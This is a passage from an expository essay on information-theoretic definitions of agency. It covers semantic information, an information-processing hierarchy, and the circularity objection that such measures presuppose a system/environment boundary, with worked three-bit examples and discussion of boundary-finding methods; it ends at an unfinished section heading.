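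Abel and colleagues also acknowledge that plasticity is always zero in a fully deterministic environment, because observations that follow strictly from the agent's own actions give it no new information. An agent on the empty grid therefore has 5.93 bits of five-step empowerment but no plasticity, and it would fail the test however well it navigated. They suggest measuring the effect of observations on the agent's memory or beliefs instead, since an agent that forgets may find even a deterministic world surprising. That version requires the modeller to specify what is inside the agent, which the interface had made unnecessary.

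### Information that keeps a system going

Empowerment accounts for survival only indirectly. Klyubin and colleagues note that once a predator has eaten the agent, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment drops to zero. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert start from survival. They call any correlation "syntactic" information, and define "semantic" information as the part of it that a system needs to keep existing.

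Their test is to destroy the correlations between a system and its environment and see whether the system becomes less likely to survive. Swapping rocks between fields barely changes how many crumble to dust within a year. Hurricanes moved to other stretches of equally warm ocean are still blowing an hour later. But food-caching birds moved to random forests are more likely to starve, because their memories of where they hid food no longer match the forest around them.

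To put numbers on this, Kolchinsky and Wolpert need a score for how well a system is managing to exist, which they call *viability*. They use the negative entropy of the system's state at some later time τ:

V = −H(S_τ)

Kolchinsky and Wolpert use low entropy as a measure of viability because living things occupy a tiny part of the states available to their atoms. Their paper cites an estimate that the possible arrangements of the bacterium *E. coli* outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million. A system that could be in almost any state is therefore almost certainly dead. But low entropy does not guarantee life, as they acknowledge, since a system can also be very predictably dead. Low entropy does not guarantee that a system keeps its identity either. A human who somehow turned into a rhinoceros need not lose any viability by this measure, because both have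 low entropy.

The method's worked example is a row of five cells. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent starts in the middle cell knowing where it is. At each step the agent moves towards where it believes the food is, and it eats once the food is in its own cell or an adjacent one. If it has not eaten by the fifth step, it dies. The dead state has 100 bits of internal entropy because there are many more ways of being dead than alive.

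At the start, the agent and its environment share log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble this information by replacing the joint distribution p(s, e) with the product p(s)·p(e), so the agent still stores a location, but one unrelated to where the food is. Then they run the same dynamics. After five steps, viability is 22.1 bits lower than without this scrambling, and this loss is the *value* of the information. The figure depends mostly on those 100 bits. The scrambled agent starves in six of the 25 equally likely combinations of food location and stored location.

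Complete scrambling does not show which of the 2.32 bits mattered, so they also scramble partially, using a coarse-graining that merges some states of the environment. The agent keeps its information about which merged group the food is in and loses the rest. Among the coarse-grainings that leave viability unchanged, they pick the one that preserves the least information, and they call what it preserves the semantic information. In this example, that coarse-graining merges cells 2, 3 and 4, because an agent in cell 3 can eat food in any of them immediately. Distinguishing the three remaining cases takes 1.37 bits, and the other 0.95 bits are accurate but do not affect viability.

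This is *stored* semantic information, which the system has from the start, like the bird's memory. *Observed* semantic information is what a system acquires over time, as when a bacterium senses food and swims towards it. To measure it, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the *transfer entropy* from environment to system at each step, I(S';E|S). This is the same formula as environmental dependence, nC, which Krakauer and colleagues associated with vortices. Here it measures the information available through perception, and the part that the system needs for survival counts towards agency. An informationally closed system has no transfer entropy from its environment, so by this definition it has no observed semantic information.

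Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest treating autonomous agency as a matter of degree, so that a system with more semantic information counts as more of an agent. They leave open whether to measure this by the amount of semantic information, its value, or its value per bit. The choice matters in a version of their model where the agent moves away from where it thinks the food is. Its information now harms it, with a value of −13.7 bits, but the amount of semantic information is still 1.37 bits because the amount counts bits that affect viability in either direction. Measured by amount, this agent has the same degree of agency as one that moves toward the food.

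They call the division into system and environment, the time span and the starting distribution "subjective" choices of the scientist, who also picks the viability function. They defend this last choice by arguing that viability, unlike a utility function, makes sense for anything from a rock to a galaxy. They hold the division fixed throughout a run, and mention that growing systems would need something more flexible. They also propose finding agents automatically by searching for the division that yields the most semantic information, but they did not carry out the search.

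### A forager with a faulty sensor

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, applied the method to a richer model in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023). A forager moves across a plane in a straight line, burning fuel, until food comes within range of its sensor. It then turns towards the food and eats it on arrival. It dies when its fuel runs out. Viability in this model is the forager's expected lifetime.

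The researchers did the scrambling by adding noise to the forager's sensor. At noise level η, the forager's new heading is off by a random angle, spread evenly over a fraction η of the full circle. Each sighting then provides log₂(1/η) bits. This is 0 bits at η = 1, when the forager sets off in a random direction, and 1 bit at η = 1/2. It grows without limit as η approaches 0, because an exact direction would take infinitely many bits to specify.

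Sowinski and colleagues simulated 10,000 lives at each of 200 noise levels. A little noise made almost no difference to lifetime, but lifetime fell sharply beyond a critical level, which they call the *semantic threshold*. A threshold makes sense geometrically, because a forager only has to aim well enough to pass within reach of the food. They report similar results with other ways of moving and other definitions of viability.

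The distinction between useful and useless bits still holds in a model with space, movement and hunger, but the model has to be tuned to show it. Sowinski and colleagues chose speeds at which starvation is a real risk. At higher speeds the forager collects so much food that it is effectively immortal, and blinding it would presumably barely affect its survival. The same forager could therefore have plenty of semantic information where food is scarce and almost none where food is abundant. They also chose conditions in which the forager barely affects its food supply, so the experiment tests its perception but not its control of the environment.

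Sowinski and colleagues call viability endogenous, meaning that it comes from the system's own dynamics, whereas the 2018 paper calls it exogenous. The 2018 description looks more accurate even for the forager, because the modellers decided that zero fuel means death. They also put the forager's fuel, target, heading and position into one list of variables and the locations of the food into another, so they had set the partition before the simulation began.

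### Ranking systems by how they process information

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A quantifiable information-processing hierarchy provides a necessary condition for detecting agency*, begin with neither control nor survival. Their preprint sorts systems by how they turn input into output, and proposes membership of the top class as a necessary condition for agency, though not a sufficient one. With x for the input, r for the output, and the noise left out, the classes are:

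- Class I: r(t) = α(t)·x(t). The system scales its input by a factor α that does not depend on the input, and it remembers nothing.
- Class II: r(t) = T[x(t)]. The transformation T can involve an internal state, so past inputs matter, but the rule itself never changes.
- Class III: r(t) = Tₜ[x(t)], with Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, r(t)). The system's own output changes the rule that it will apply next.

Kagan and colleagues simulated one device from each class. Their "thermostat" reproduced an alternating signal at one of two strengths. Their second device was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has already received. Its output plotted against its input formed a closed loop, which they take as a sign of memory. For Class III, they added a slow controller that adjusted the strength and offset of the signal reaching the memristor. The loop then drifted,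 which they take as a sign of adaptation.

Some of the paper's classifications are questionable. The simulated thermostat switches according to a timer and ignores its input, whereas a real thermostat responds to its input. The paper also puts on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is the engineering term for on/off control.

The larger problem is that x and r must again be specified first. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between a system and its surroundings can be fuzzy, especially where one system sits inside another, but they give no method for drawing it. In their own adaptive device, the choice of boundary determines whether the necessary condition for agency is met. A controller receives an outside signal u, converts it into a voltage V = A·u + b, and applies V to a memristor, while slowly adjusting A and b. If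 u is the input, the device belongs to Class III and meets the condition. If V is the input, the controller lies outside the system, and what remains is an ordinary memristor in Class II, which does not meet it.

Even with u as the input, a modeller could count a and b as extra internal state rather than as changes to the rule, because they follow fixed equations of their own. The whole device would then be a Class II system with a richer memory. Kagan and colleagues reject the idea that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, because agency would then no longer be an objective feature of a system. But the class they would assign to this device still depends on how the modeller describes it.

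Class III also does not require an output to affect the world, or an adaptation to benefit the system. Empowerment and semantic information are better in this respect, because they tie a score to control or to persistence. But the modeller still has to decide where the system ends before applying them, as an example that Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention in passing shows. An artificial pancreas measures a person's blood glucose and delivers insulin. Scrambling its readings may kill the person, so the readings clearly carry semantic information. If the device belongs to the environment, the environment is measuring the person. If it belongs to the system, the same readings are part of how the system maintains itself, like the work of a healthy pancreas.

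## What is the circularity objection?

Critics see a general fault in cases like the artificial pancreas, where the modeller has to place the boundary before applying the measure. Their complaint runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can apply an information-theoretic criterion for agency, such as high self-prediction or informational closure, without first dividing the variables into a system and an environment.
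2. That partition separates the agent from everything that is not the agent.
3. A criterion whose user must already know which thing is the agent cannot explain what makes that thing an agent.
4. Therefore no such criterion explains what makes something an agent.

This is the *circularity objection*. The numbered version is a reconstruction. Its premises come mostly from admissions by people who design and use the measures, most of whom stop well short of step 4.

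The objection applies when someone uses a formula to define what an agent is, or to find agents where nobody knows what to look for, as the visitors to the exoplanet must. It doesn't apply to measuring something already identified. A doctor can take a patient's temperature without a theory of what makes the patient a single organism. Similarly, when Albantakis compared the autonomy of 97 evolved networks, she already knew what the networks were and only wanted to know how they differed.

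### What the designers of the measures admit

In the abstract of *Autonomy*, Bertschinger and colleagues admit that they take the distinction between system and environment for granted. They mention this as one of the subtle points their analysis brought to light, but do not call it circular.

Krakauer and colleagues are more explicit in their 2014 preprint. In the first of its closing caveats, headed "The partitioning requirement", they concede that they defined autonomy and closure in terms of system and environment without discussing how to identify the best variables for either. They doubted that anyone could know the right variables or time scale beforehand, and hoped an algorithm would determine them all together. Earlier in the preprint, they criticize other work on similar grounds, writing that almost all definitions of individuality begin by assuming a set of members and its complement,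 as with the immune system's self and non-self or the reactions inside a cell membrane. They compare the task to separating figure from ground in a picture, where it would be cheating to assume that the two are already distinct.

*A macro agent and its actions* states the objection most bluntly. Albantakis and her co-authors write that an agent must at least be an open system that interacts with an environment, and that this "immediately poses a methodological problem" because researchers typically take the boundaries of such systems as given. Their examples include Krakauer's preprint, Kolchinsky and Wolpert's paper on semantic information, an earlier paper by Albantakis herself, and a 2014 paper on integrated information. The list is a little harsh, since both Krakauer's group and Kolchinsky and Wolpert had at least proposed to search for boundaries. The article also later cites the 2014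 paper as a source of tools for finding an entity's borders.

The assumed boundary can greatly affect the result. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel and colleagues evolved simulated creatures whose "brains" had up to eight on-off nodes: two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes. They traced the causes of each motor state and calculated the share of causal strength that lay in hidden nodes, which they counted as internal, rather than in sensors, which the environment drives. At one moment in one trial, a sensor and a hidden node called D together caused a motor to be off, with a strength of 1.415 bits. The method divides the strength equally between the two nodes, so about 0.71 bits counted as internal. If they had drawn the boundary to exclude D, the same causal analysis would have given an internal share of zero. Juel and colleagues acknowledge that "agent" in their paper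 just means "the predefined set of nodes".

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, finds the assumption in the *perception-action loop*, a model shared by much of this work, including empowerment, informational closure and the 2008 autonomy measure. At every time step, the model has one random variable for the agent (or its memory) and one for the environment, and each influences the other. The model therefore fixes which variables belong to the agent at any one moment and which later variables belong to the same agent. Biehl remarks that both are usually "given without any justification", though he credits Krakauer and colleagues with dropping the first assumption and searching for the right variables. Ignoring whether an agent is present at all let researchers concentrate on how agents learn or control things, and Biehl thinks their success justified this choice,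 but it does not suit someone who wants a general definition.

Biehl also reports an argument by Orseau and Ring, who pointed out in 2012 that a realistic environment can overwrite an agent's memory. They concluded that the most realistic case has only one memory, with the agent's data embedded in it, and they left open where in that memory the agent ends and the environment begins. Baltieri lists the same gap as a limitation in lecture slides on the informational individual: "No clear rule to generate agent-environment partitions".

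Some of these critics have a reason to stress the gap, because they favour rival proposals. Albantakis and her co-authors favour integrated information, and Biehl favours patterns spread over space and time. But readers can check the gap for themselves, because the formulas for A*, A, nC and NTIC all contain S and none specifies how to choose it.

Work from 2026 has the same difficulty. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* sets the boundary aside, but telling an internal cause from an external one still requires first distinguishing the system from its environment. *Closure of Self-Determining System Based on Causal and Constitutive Relations* (2026) calls defining the boundary of a self-determining system "a central challenge". It suggests that a boundary is a closed loop of causal and constitutive relations (the latter are, roughly, relations between a thing and what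 makes it up), while the system stays open to causal influence from outside.

In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) raise a related objection to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which measures how well an agent achieves goals across many environments. They argue that the definition presumes an agent with a well-defined boundary, and so leaves out the processes by which an agent becomes distinct from its surroundings. Measures that take the partition as given similarly leave out these processes when applied to something like the tessellation automaton, which builds its own membrane.

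### The same world under six partitions

The three-unit example, in which a and b swap values and c keeps its own, shows the problem at its smallest. With a separate fair coin toss for each bit at the start, the six partitions score as follows:

| System | Environment | Self-prediction A* (bits) | Environmental dependence nC (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | b, c | 0 | 1 |
| {b} | a, c | 0 | 1 |
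| {c} | a, b | 1 | 0 |
| {a, b} | c | 2 | 0 |
| {a, c} | b | 1 | 1 |
| {b, c} | a | 1 | 1 |

If the system is {a}, its next state is b's current value. The current value of a carries no information about b, so A* is 0, and the environment, which contains b, supplies the whole missing bit. If the system is {a, b}, its two values swap at each step, so both next values can be predicted from the current pair, and c adds no information. If the system is {a, c}, c's next value can be predicted from within the system, but predicting a's next value requires b, which is now in the environment.

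The dynamics are identical in all six rows. A modeller who starts with {a} finds a system driven completely by its surroundings, like the weathervane. One who starts with {a, b} finds a system that determines its entire future, and one who starts with {a, c} finds something halfway between. {a} and {b, c} come from the same cut, with the labels "system" and "environment" swapped, yet the state of {a} gives no information about its own future, while the state of {b, c} gives a full bit about its own.

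The differences come from the partition alone. The choice between A* and A cannot explain them, because the three bits start out independent, so conditioning on the environment removes nothing and A equals A* in every row. Intervening doesn't change the scores either if the experimenter sets each bit by a fair coin toss.

### Three charges that often travel together

People who bring up this problem may be making any of three accusations, and an answer to one need not answer the others.

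One form of the objection is *circular definition*, in which the account uses the agent to define the agent. This is like defining a citizen as anyone on the list of citizens. The list may be accurate, and everyone who consults it may get the same result, but it does not explain what makes a person a citizen.

Another is *arbitrariness*, where the verdict depends on a choice that the modeller had no good reason to make one way rather than another. A definition can be arbitrary without being circular. A train's speed depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but one can define speed without knowing the train's speed. The list of citizens, by contrast, is circular but gives one stable answer.

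How much of a problem an arbitrary boundary is depends on what one wants to use the concept of agency for. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) accepts the relativity that Kagan and colleagues reject, and argues that an observer has to settle the boundary before attributing agency.

The remaining charge is *regress*. A modeller may respond to the charge of arbitrariness by giving a rule for choosing the partition. But if that rule depends on another choice of the same kind, the modeller needs a rule for that choice too, and so on.

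One version of the regress concerns who draws the boundary. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* argues that if an outside agent has to define the difference between a system and its surroundings, "an infinite regress occurs", presumably because the outside agent needs a boundary too. According to the paper, this is why Barandiaran and colleagues required individuals to define their own identity. But the regress follows only if the boundary exists because someone drew it. A boundary can exist before anyone identifies it. For example, the pair {a, b} is informationally closed whether or not anyone has computed its nC.

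The other version concerns the rule itself, and it comes out most clearly in a forum exchange on *natural abstractions*. These are summaries of the world, such as the pressure of a gas, that supposedly any capable observer would find useful. Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, discusses them with the researcher John Wentworth. Pressure groups the possible arrangements of the gas molecules in one way. Someone who cares only about the position of one particular molecule would group them in another, and knowing the pressure would tell that person nothing about where the molecule is. Soto concludes that pressure is a natural summary only for observers who care about certain things. (These groupings are coarse-grainings rather than partitions of variables, but the argument has the same structure.)

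Wentworth replied that observers cannot track whatever they like, because their instruments have limited precision and chaotic motion soon makes the position of a single molecule unpredictable from imprecise data. Pressure, temperature and volume then summarise nearly everything such an observer can use for prediction. Soto accepted this but pointed out that the summary now depends on the observer's senses, so it rests on a choice of sensors instead of a choice of goals.

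A reader then suggested that the natural groupings are the parts of the world that can affect a surprisingly large share of everything else. Soto replied that this defines a grouping as natural by its effects on other groupings, so someone must already have chosen which others count. He argued that counting all of them would not help, because for any grouping one can construct just as many others that it affects. A comment on the forum post *Natural latents: the concepts* raises the same objection to explaining categories by clusters of shared features. Dogs do form a cluster if one looks at fur and genomes, but a person has to know something about dogs to pick those features. The commenter says this has "passed the buck" from the choice of object to the choice of properties.

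A rule for finding agents can be circular in the same way. One such rule would choose the partition whose system has the most control over its surroundings, as measured by empowerment. Measuring empowerment requires choosing a sensor, and with a as the actuator, the result was 1 bit or 0 depending on whether b or c was the sensor. The rule would therefore depend on a prior choice of what the system is supposed to sense.

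Still, a regress can stop in two ways. First, different starting points can lead to the same place, so that the initial choice matters little. Wentworth argues that observers who keep extending their senses, as people do when they build thermal cameras to detect infrared, may end up tracking much the same features wherever they began. Soto found this reasonable but wanted more quantitative arguments. Second, there could be a rule that requires no further choice of partition.

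### Testing every candidate

The obvious reply to the charge of circular definition is that a criterion can serve as a test without assuming the result. Testing whether 91 is prime requires a number to test, but does not presuppose that the number is prime, and 91 fails because it equals 7 × 13. Similarly, nC has to be applied to a candidate, but the candidate can fail.

Krakauer and colleagues described this procedure in 2014, in the same preprint where they conceded the gap. The procedure is to pick arbitrary partitions, apply a suitable criterion, and keep only the partitions that meet it. On this view, step 2 of the objection is false as stated, because a partition separates a *candidate* from everything else, and the criterion determines whether the candidate is an agent. S in the formula can therefore stand for any candidate, even one made of parts of unrelated objects.

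The reply is correct about the formula, but it does not justify every use of it. If a modeller selects S because it looks like an agent and scores only S, the modeller has made the selection, not the criterion. The test is still not circular, since S could have failed. But the half-cat was not scored, and without its score nobody can tell whether the criterion tracks agents or is simply easy to satisfy. Juel and colleagues were in this position with their predefined nodes, as were Ikegami and colleagues with the cells that tracking software had outlined. Answering the objection properly requires applying the criterion to every candidate.

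The criterion must also be selective. In the three-unit example, informational closure (nC = 0) is selective because it accepts {c} and {a, b} and rejects the other four candidates. It separates the two swapping bits from the bit that does not interact with them, and a modeller who began with {a} would get the same list as one who began with {c}.

A small change to the rules undoes this result. If every bit keeps its own value, all six candidates are closed and meet the criterion, so a modeller who wants to name one as *the* system has to rely on personal preference. If instead the bits copy one another in a ring (a' = b, b' = c, c' = a), each single bit scores A* = 0 and nC = 1, each pair scores A* = 1 and nC = 1, and no candidate meets the criterion. Finding no candidates is less of a problem, since a world may contain no agents. Krakauer and colleagues allow for systems in which no grouping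 of processes is favoured, and call them non-individualistic.

The comparison with primes also works less well when candidates overlap. Whether 7 is prime has no bearing on whether 11 is, but {a, b} and {b, c} both contain b. If a criterion accepted both, we would have to say that b belongs to two agents at once or find a reason to drop one of them. Krakauer and colleagues welcome nested individuals, because they want to count organelles as individuals inside cells and cells as individuals inside bodies. They say less about candidates that share a part when neither contains the other.

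Testing every candidate also weakens the charge of arbitrariness. The six rows of the table are better read as facts about six different groups of variables than as conflicting verdicts on one world. The charge still has force when people mean to talk about the same thing but draw its boundary differently. Two researchers may agree that a simulated creature is the agent but disagree about whether its sensors belong to it. If both versions pass the test with different scores, the question of how autonomous the creature is has two answers, and the test gives no reason to prefer either.

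Testing every candidate avoids the regress because it requires no rule for choosing a partition, and so no second rule to justify the first. It does require a criterion for accepting candidates, and the choice of criterion makes a large difference. Closure accepts {c} and {a, b}. Someone influenced by Kolchinsky and Wolpert might instead require a system both to predict part of its own future and to take in information from outside, so that A* and nC are both above zero. That criterion accepts {a, c} and {b, c}, which are among the candidates that closure rejects, and it rejects {c} and {a, b}.

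Anyone who defines a word has to decide what to mean by it, so choosing a criterion is not in itself a vicious regress. The regress returns if the only argument for a criterion is that it draws the right boundaries around cells and animals, since someone must already have drawn those boundaries. Even this may be tolerable if the criterion also gives sensible answers in unfamiliar cases. Similarly, people sorted hot things from cold by touch before they had thermometers, and later used thermometers to correct those judgments.

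The measures also have a more mechanical problem. Krakauer and colleagues showed in 2014 that neither A* nor A can fall as a candidate system takes in more variables. In the three-unit example, A* rises from 0 for {a} to 2 for {a, b}, and adding c raises it to 3 but leaves no environment. A modeller who compared every candidate by self-prediction would therefore find that no part of the world scores higher than the whole.

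## Can the boundary be found by trying every partition?

Krakauer and colleagues propose finding an individual by expanding a candidate system. The modeller moves one or more variables from the environment into the system and recomputes the scores. If self-prediction rises and environmental dependence falls, that is evidence that the new variables belong to the individual. If self-prediction does not rise, the modeller has only added part of the environment.

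Call the variables that move X and whatever remains of the environment R, so that E consists of X and R together. The environmental dependence of the enlarged system is then

nC_new = nC − I(S';X|S) + I(X';R|S,X,S')

The subtracted term is how much X helped predict the system's next state while X was outside the system. Once X is inside, this no longer counts as an outside influence. The added term is the influence of the remaining environment on X, which did not count while X was outside. Either term can be larger, so nC can rise or fall.

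Both happen in the three-unit example, where a and b swap values and c keeps its own:

| Move | A* (bits) | nC (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Add b to {a} | 0 → 2 | 1 → 0 |
| Add c to {a} | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Add a to {c} | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Add c to {a, b} | 2 → 3 | 0 → 0 |

Adding b to {a} brings the only thing a depended on inside the set. Adding a to {c} introduces a dependence on something outside the set, because a depends on b.

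### Why self-prediction never falls

In none of these moves does A* go down, and the chain rule shows that it never can. The enlarged system's self-prediction is I(S',X';S,X). Split off the information about S' first, and then split that between S and X:

I(S',X';S,X) = I(S';S,X) + I(X';S,X|S')
= I(S';S) + I(S';X|S) + I(X';S,X|S')

The term I(S';S) is the old A*. The other two terms are conditional mutual informations, which are never negative because extra knowledge cannot, on average, increase uncertainty. The new A* is therefore at least as large as the old one.

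The same steps work for conditional self-prediction if R is known throughout:

I(S',X';S,X|R) = I(S';X|R) + I(S';S|X,R) + I(X';S,X|R,S')

X and R together make up the old environment, so the middle term is I(S';S|E), which is the old A. The other two terms again cannot be negative.

Maximising either score therefore selects the whole world, or something that ties with it. In the three-unit example, {a, b, c} beats {a, b} even though c interacts with nothing, because c's present state gives one extra bit of information about c's own future. In general, when two things neither interact nor share any information, the information each one's present state gives about its own future adds up. Grouping a bird with a stone on another continent increases the total by exactly the amount of information the stone's present state gives about the stone's future.

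Adding a variable raises A* unless it brings no new predictable information, as with a constant, a fresh coin toss at every step, or an exact duplicate of something already inside. So this rule would include the stone but exclude a perfect backup of one of the bird's parts.

In their 2014 preprint, Krakauer and colleagues describe "titrating" the boundary until further additions make the system no better at predicting its future. They expect that adding metabolism to a description of an animal's motor system would greatly improve predictions of its behaviour. Adding the metabolism of its favourite prey, or the limbs of a second animal, probably would not improve "our prediction of the organism".

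This calculation differs from A* because it keeps the prediction target fixed at S', the original organism, while A* also counts predictions about whatever has just been added. With a fixed target, the gain from adding X is only I(S';X|S), which is zero for the stone. In the three-unit example, a modeller who starts with {a} and only wants to predict a' would add b and then stop.

But a fixed target has a different problem. The modeller now has to include inside the boundary everything that affects the organism and can't be predicted from the organism's own state. A plant's next state depends on the sunlight reaching it, so the sunlight would have to become part of the plant.

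### Using both scores together

Perhaps a modeller should accept a variable only if A* rises and nC falls. Starting from {a}, this rule accepts b and then rejects c, because nC is already 0 and cannot fall. Starting from {c}, it rejects everything. The rule therefore gives {a, b} and {c}, the result most people would want in this small world.

Whether the rule succeeds depends on where the modeller starts. If the modeller starts from {a, c}, adding b raises A* from 1 to 3 and lowers nC from 1 to 0, so the rule ends up drawing the boundary around the whole world.

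The rule also fails when the bits copy one another in a ring (a' = b, b' = c, c' = a). From {a}, adding b raises A* from 0 to 1, but nC stays at 1 because the pair depends on c. The rule therefore stops at {a}, although only the complete ring determines its own future. If we relax the rule to accept any addition that raises A* without raising nC, it finds the whole ring, but it also adds c to {a, b} in the original example. Adding two variables at once would solve the ring of three, but a ring of ten would require adding nine at once, and checking every combination of additions amounts to trying every partition.

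The 2014 preprint offers another test, which requires no data about the environment. A system is *sufficient* if, given its present state, its previous state doesn't help predict its next one. In the three-unit example, {a, b} and {c} pass this test, but {a} fails. The next value of a is the present value of b, which is the previous value of a, so a's previous value provides information about its next value that its present value does not. This suggests that something outside {a} is storing that information.

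Unfortunately, so do {a, b, c} and, in the ring, {a}. In the ring, a's value takes three steps to return, so looking only one step back reveals nothing. Krakauer and colleagues prove that an informationally closed system is always sufficient, but the ring shows that a sufficient system need not be closed.

### What changed between 2014 and 2020

The two versions of the paper make different claims about the procedure. The preprint presents it under the heading "Algorithmic identification of individual boundaries" and sets out to use the algorithms to identify individuals. It notes that neither autonomy score can decrease, but draws no conclusion from this.

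In the published version, the same formulas come at the end of a worked example, and Krakauer and colleagues conclude that A* and A are "not sufficient to detect the precise boundaries between individuals". They write that finding precise boundaries would require a penalty on system size to determine when the growth should stop, and that finding the optimal partition is not their objective. They also say that individuals maximise their prediction of the future while minimising their "coding capacity", but give no rate for trading one against the other.

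Anyone who cites the 2020 paper as a working method for locating boundaries therefore has to supply the cost function themselves.

### Putting a price on size

The simplest option is to divide A* by the number of variables. In the three-unit example, {a} and {b} then score 0, {a, c} and {b, c} score 1/2, and {c}, {a, b} and {a, b, c} all score 1. This rules out the four candidates that depend on something outside themselves, but leaves the other three tied, including {a, b, c}, which is the whole world.

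Copying errors can easily break the tie in the wrong direction. Suppose that a and b make mistakes one time in ten when they copy each other. Each then provides 0.53 bits of information about the other's next value, instead of 1. The pair scores 0.53 per variable, adding c raises the average to 0.69, and c alone scores 1. Dividing by size stops the modeller from including everything, but it favours whatever changes most predictably, which in most landscapes means the stones.

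A modeller could instead subtract a fixed penalty for each variable. If the penalty is below 1 bit, the whole three-unit world wins. If it is above 1 bit, every candidate has a negative score. At exactly 1 bit, the same three candidates tie again. No fixed penalty makes {a, b} the sole winner.

If a group of n variables carries a penalty of μn² bits, {a, b} scores higher than any other group for any μ between 1/5 and 1/3. But this penalty favours groups of a particular size. A group of n bits that predicts itself perfectly scores n − μn², which is highest when n is about 1/(2μ). With μ = 1/4, the ideal size is two, so the modeller's choice of μ had, in effect, already favoured a pair.

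### Groups of species in a simulated ecosystem

In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) tried division by size on a much richer simulated world, the Tangled Nature model. Each species is a string of ten binary digits, so there are 1,024 possible species. Any species has a one-in-four chance of affecting any other, with a random strength between −1 and 1, so species can help, compete with or prey on each other.

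At each time step, the simulation picks an individual at random and kills it with probability 0.2. It then picks another at random, which produces an offspring with probability 1/(1 + exp(−H)), where

H = (33/N) Σⱼ Jᵢⱼnⱼ − N/143

Here i is the individual's species, nⱼ is the population of species j, Jᵢⱼ is the effect of species j on species i, and N is the total population. Individuals reproduce more when they live among helpful species and less when the world is crowded. The mutation rate is the probability that each digit of the offspring's string flips, and any flip makes the offspring a member of a different species.

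When the mutation rate is low, a small set of species settles into a stable arrangement that lasts until a disruptive mutant appears. Many species then die out and a different set takes over. As the rate rises, these periods of reorganisation get longer. At a rate of 0.042 they take up about half the time, and beyond 0.05 no stable arrangement forms.

For each mutation rate, Rajpal and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations. They estimated the probabilities for each generation across runs, rather than averaging along a single run, because the populations keep shifting over time. They treated the populations of K species as the system, with K from 1 to 15, and scored it by A*/K. They report scoring 10,000 groups of each size (the methods section gives a maximum of 100,000), drawn from a list that put the most populous groups first.

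| Mutation rate | Group size with the highest average score |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 | 5 to 6 species |
| 0.04 | 3 species |
| 0.042 and 0.045 | 1 species |

Rajpal and colleagues conclude that groups of species can act as evolutionary units, and that these units break up as the mutation rate approaches the point where no population is stable.

They summarise the theory behind the score by saying that a subsystem is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if any addition "hinders its predictability". The proof above shows that no addition can lower A*, so a group of fifteen species must have at least as much self-prediction as any six of its members. Only A*/K can fall, so the peak at five or six species comes from dividing by K.

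They divide the score because estimates of mutual information from limited data tend to come out too high, by an amount that grows with the number of variables. However, this error should be small with 10,000 runs. For two unrelated sets of six variables, the usual formula for normally distributed data puts it below 0.003 bits. The formula also has the error growing with the square of K, whereas dividing by six removes five sixths of the score. Unless the scores were tiny, the division mostly penalizes larger sets of variables.

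If the species were independent of each other, a group's score would be the average of its members' scores, whatever its size. Groups of six that score higher than single species therefore suggest that their members carry information about one another's futures. Rajpal and colleagues also ran a neutral version of the model, in which every species affected every other equally, and found no organisation beyond pairs. This supports their view that the groups depend on a particular pattern of interactions, which in their simulations included a strong predator-prey relationship.

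The sampling might have exaggerated the difference. There are only 1,024 single species to score, while the seventeen most populous species alone can form 12,376 groups of six. If the average for single species included many rare ones and the average for groups of six did not, the groups would have had an advantage. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since single species scored higher at 0.042 and 0.045.

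The more important limitation for the boundary problem is that the table gives only a typical size. It does not show which six species make up an individual, or whether two high-scoring groups that share five members are one individual or two. Later in the paper, Rajpal and colleagues needed a boundary to measure information flowing between a group and its environment, and they counted all the species outside the chosen group as the environment.

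### What could justify one cost over another?

A penalty meant to correct for limited data should shrink as the data accumulate. Two researchers who had watched the same creature for different lengths of time would then draw its boundary in different places. With unlimited data the penalty would vanish, and the highest-scoring agent would again be the whole world.

Bourrat complains that Krakauer and colleagues consider only how accurately a system predicts itself. On practical grounds, Bourrat prefers a 2016 proposal by Eric Libby and colleagues, which also counts the resources needed for measurement and computation. In that proposal's example, two species of fungus and two of alga combine into lichens, and someone with limited computing power can predict the population fairly well by keeping track of the lichens. Bourrat describes the scores fairly but doesn't mention that Krakauer and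 colleagues called for a penalty on size in their 2020 paper.

In Bourrat's account, an individual is a group that we can safely replace with a summary. Suppose we sort a population of cells into groups and want to predict where each group will be later. We can follow every cell and average at the end, or we can average first and follow only the averages, which takes less computation. If the two predictions differ by less than some threshold, we may treat the groups as individuals. For example, three cells heading in directions 240°, 220° and 200° have an average heading of 220°, and no cell is more than 20° off. Three cells heading at 350°, 240° and 80° average about 223°, which is wrong by 143° for one of them, so the average would be a poor summary of that group.

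Bourrat adds that the same grouping should work for several traits at once. Cells that swim towards the same food share a direction without being parts of one organism, and they may scatter in response to light.

On this account, adding a member to a group can reduce accuracy, because averaging discards information, whereas A* keeps every variable in full. A modeller who cared only about accuracy would never form a group, since leaving every cell on its own produces no error. Under A*, the same modeller would include every variable. In both cases, the penalty weighed against accuracy moves the boundary to somewhere between these extremes.

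Bourrat takes computation into account because computing power is always limited. If following one entity for one time step takes one operation, then with 100 operations we can follow ten cells for ten steps or two groups for fifty, so grouping lets us see further ahead. With 500 operations, we could follow all ten cells for fifty steps, and this reason for grouping them would disappear. Bourrat accepts this dependence on the predictor and calls the resulting individuals "quasi-ontological", meaning that we have good reason to treat them as if they were real in their own right. This is sensible for a biologist choosing a unit of study, but less helpful for deciding whether something is an agent, since a faster computer should not change the answer.

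### The smallest region that works

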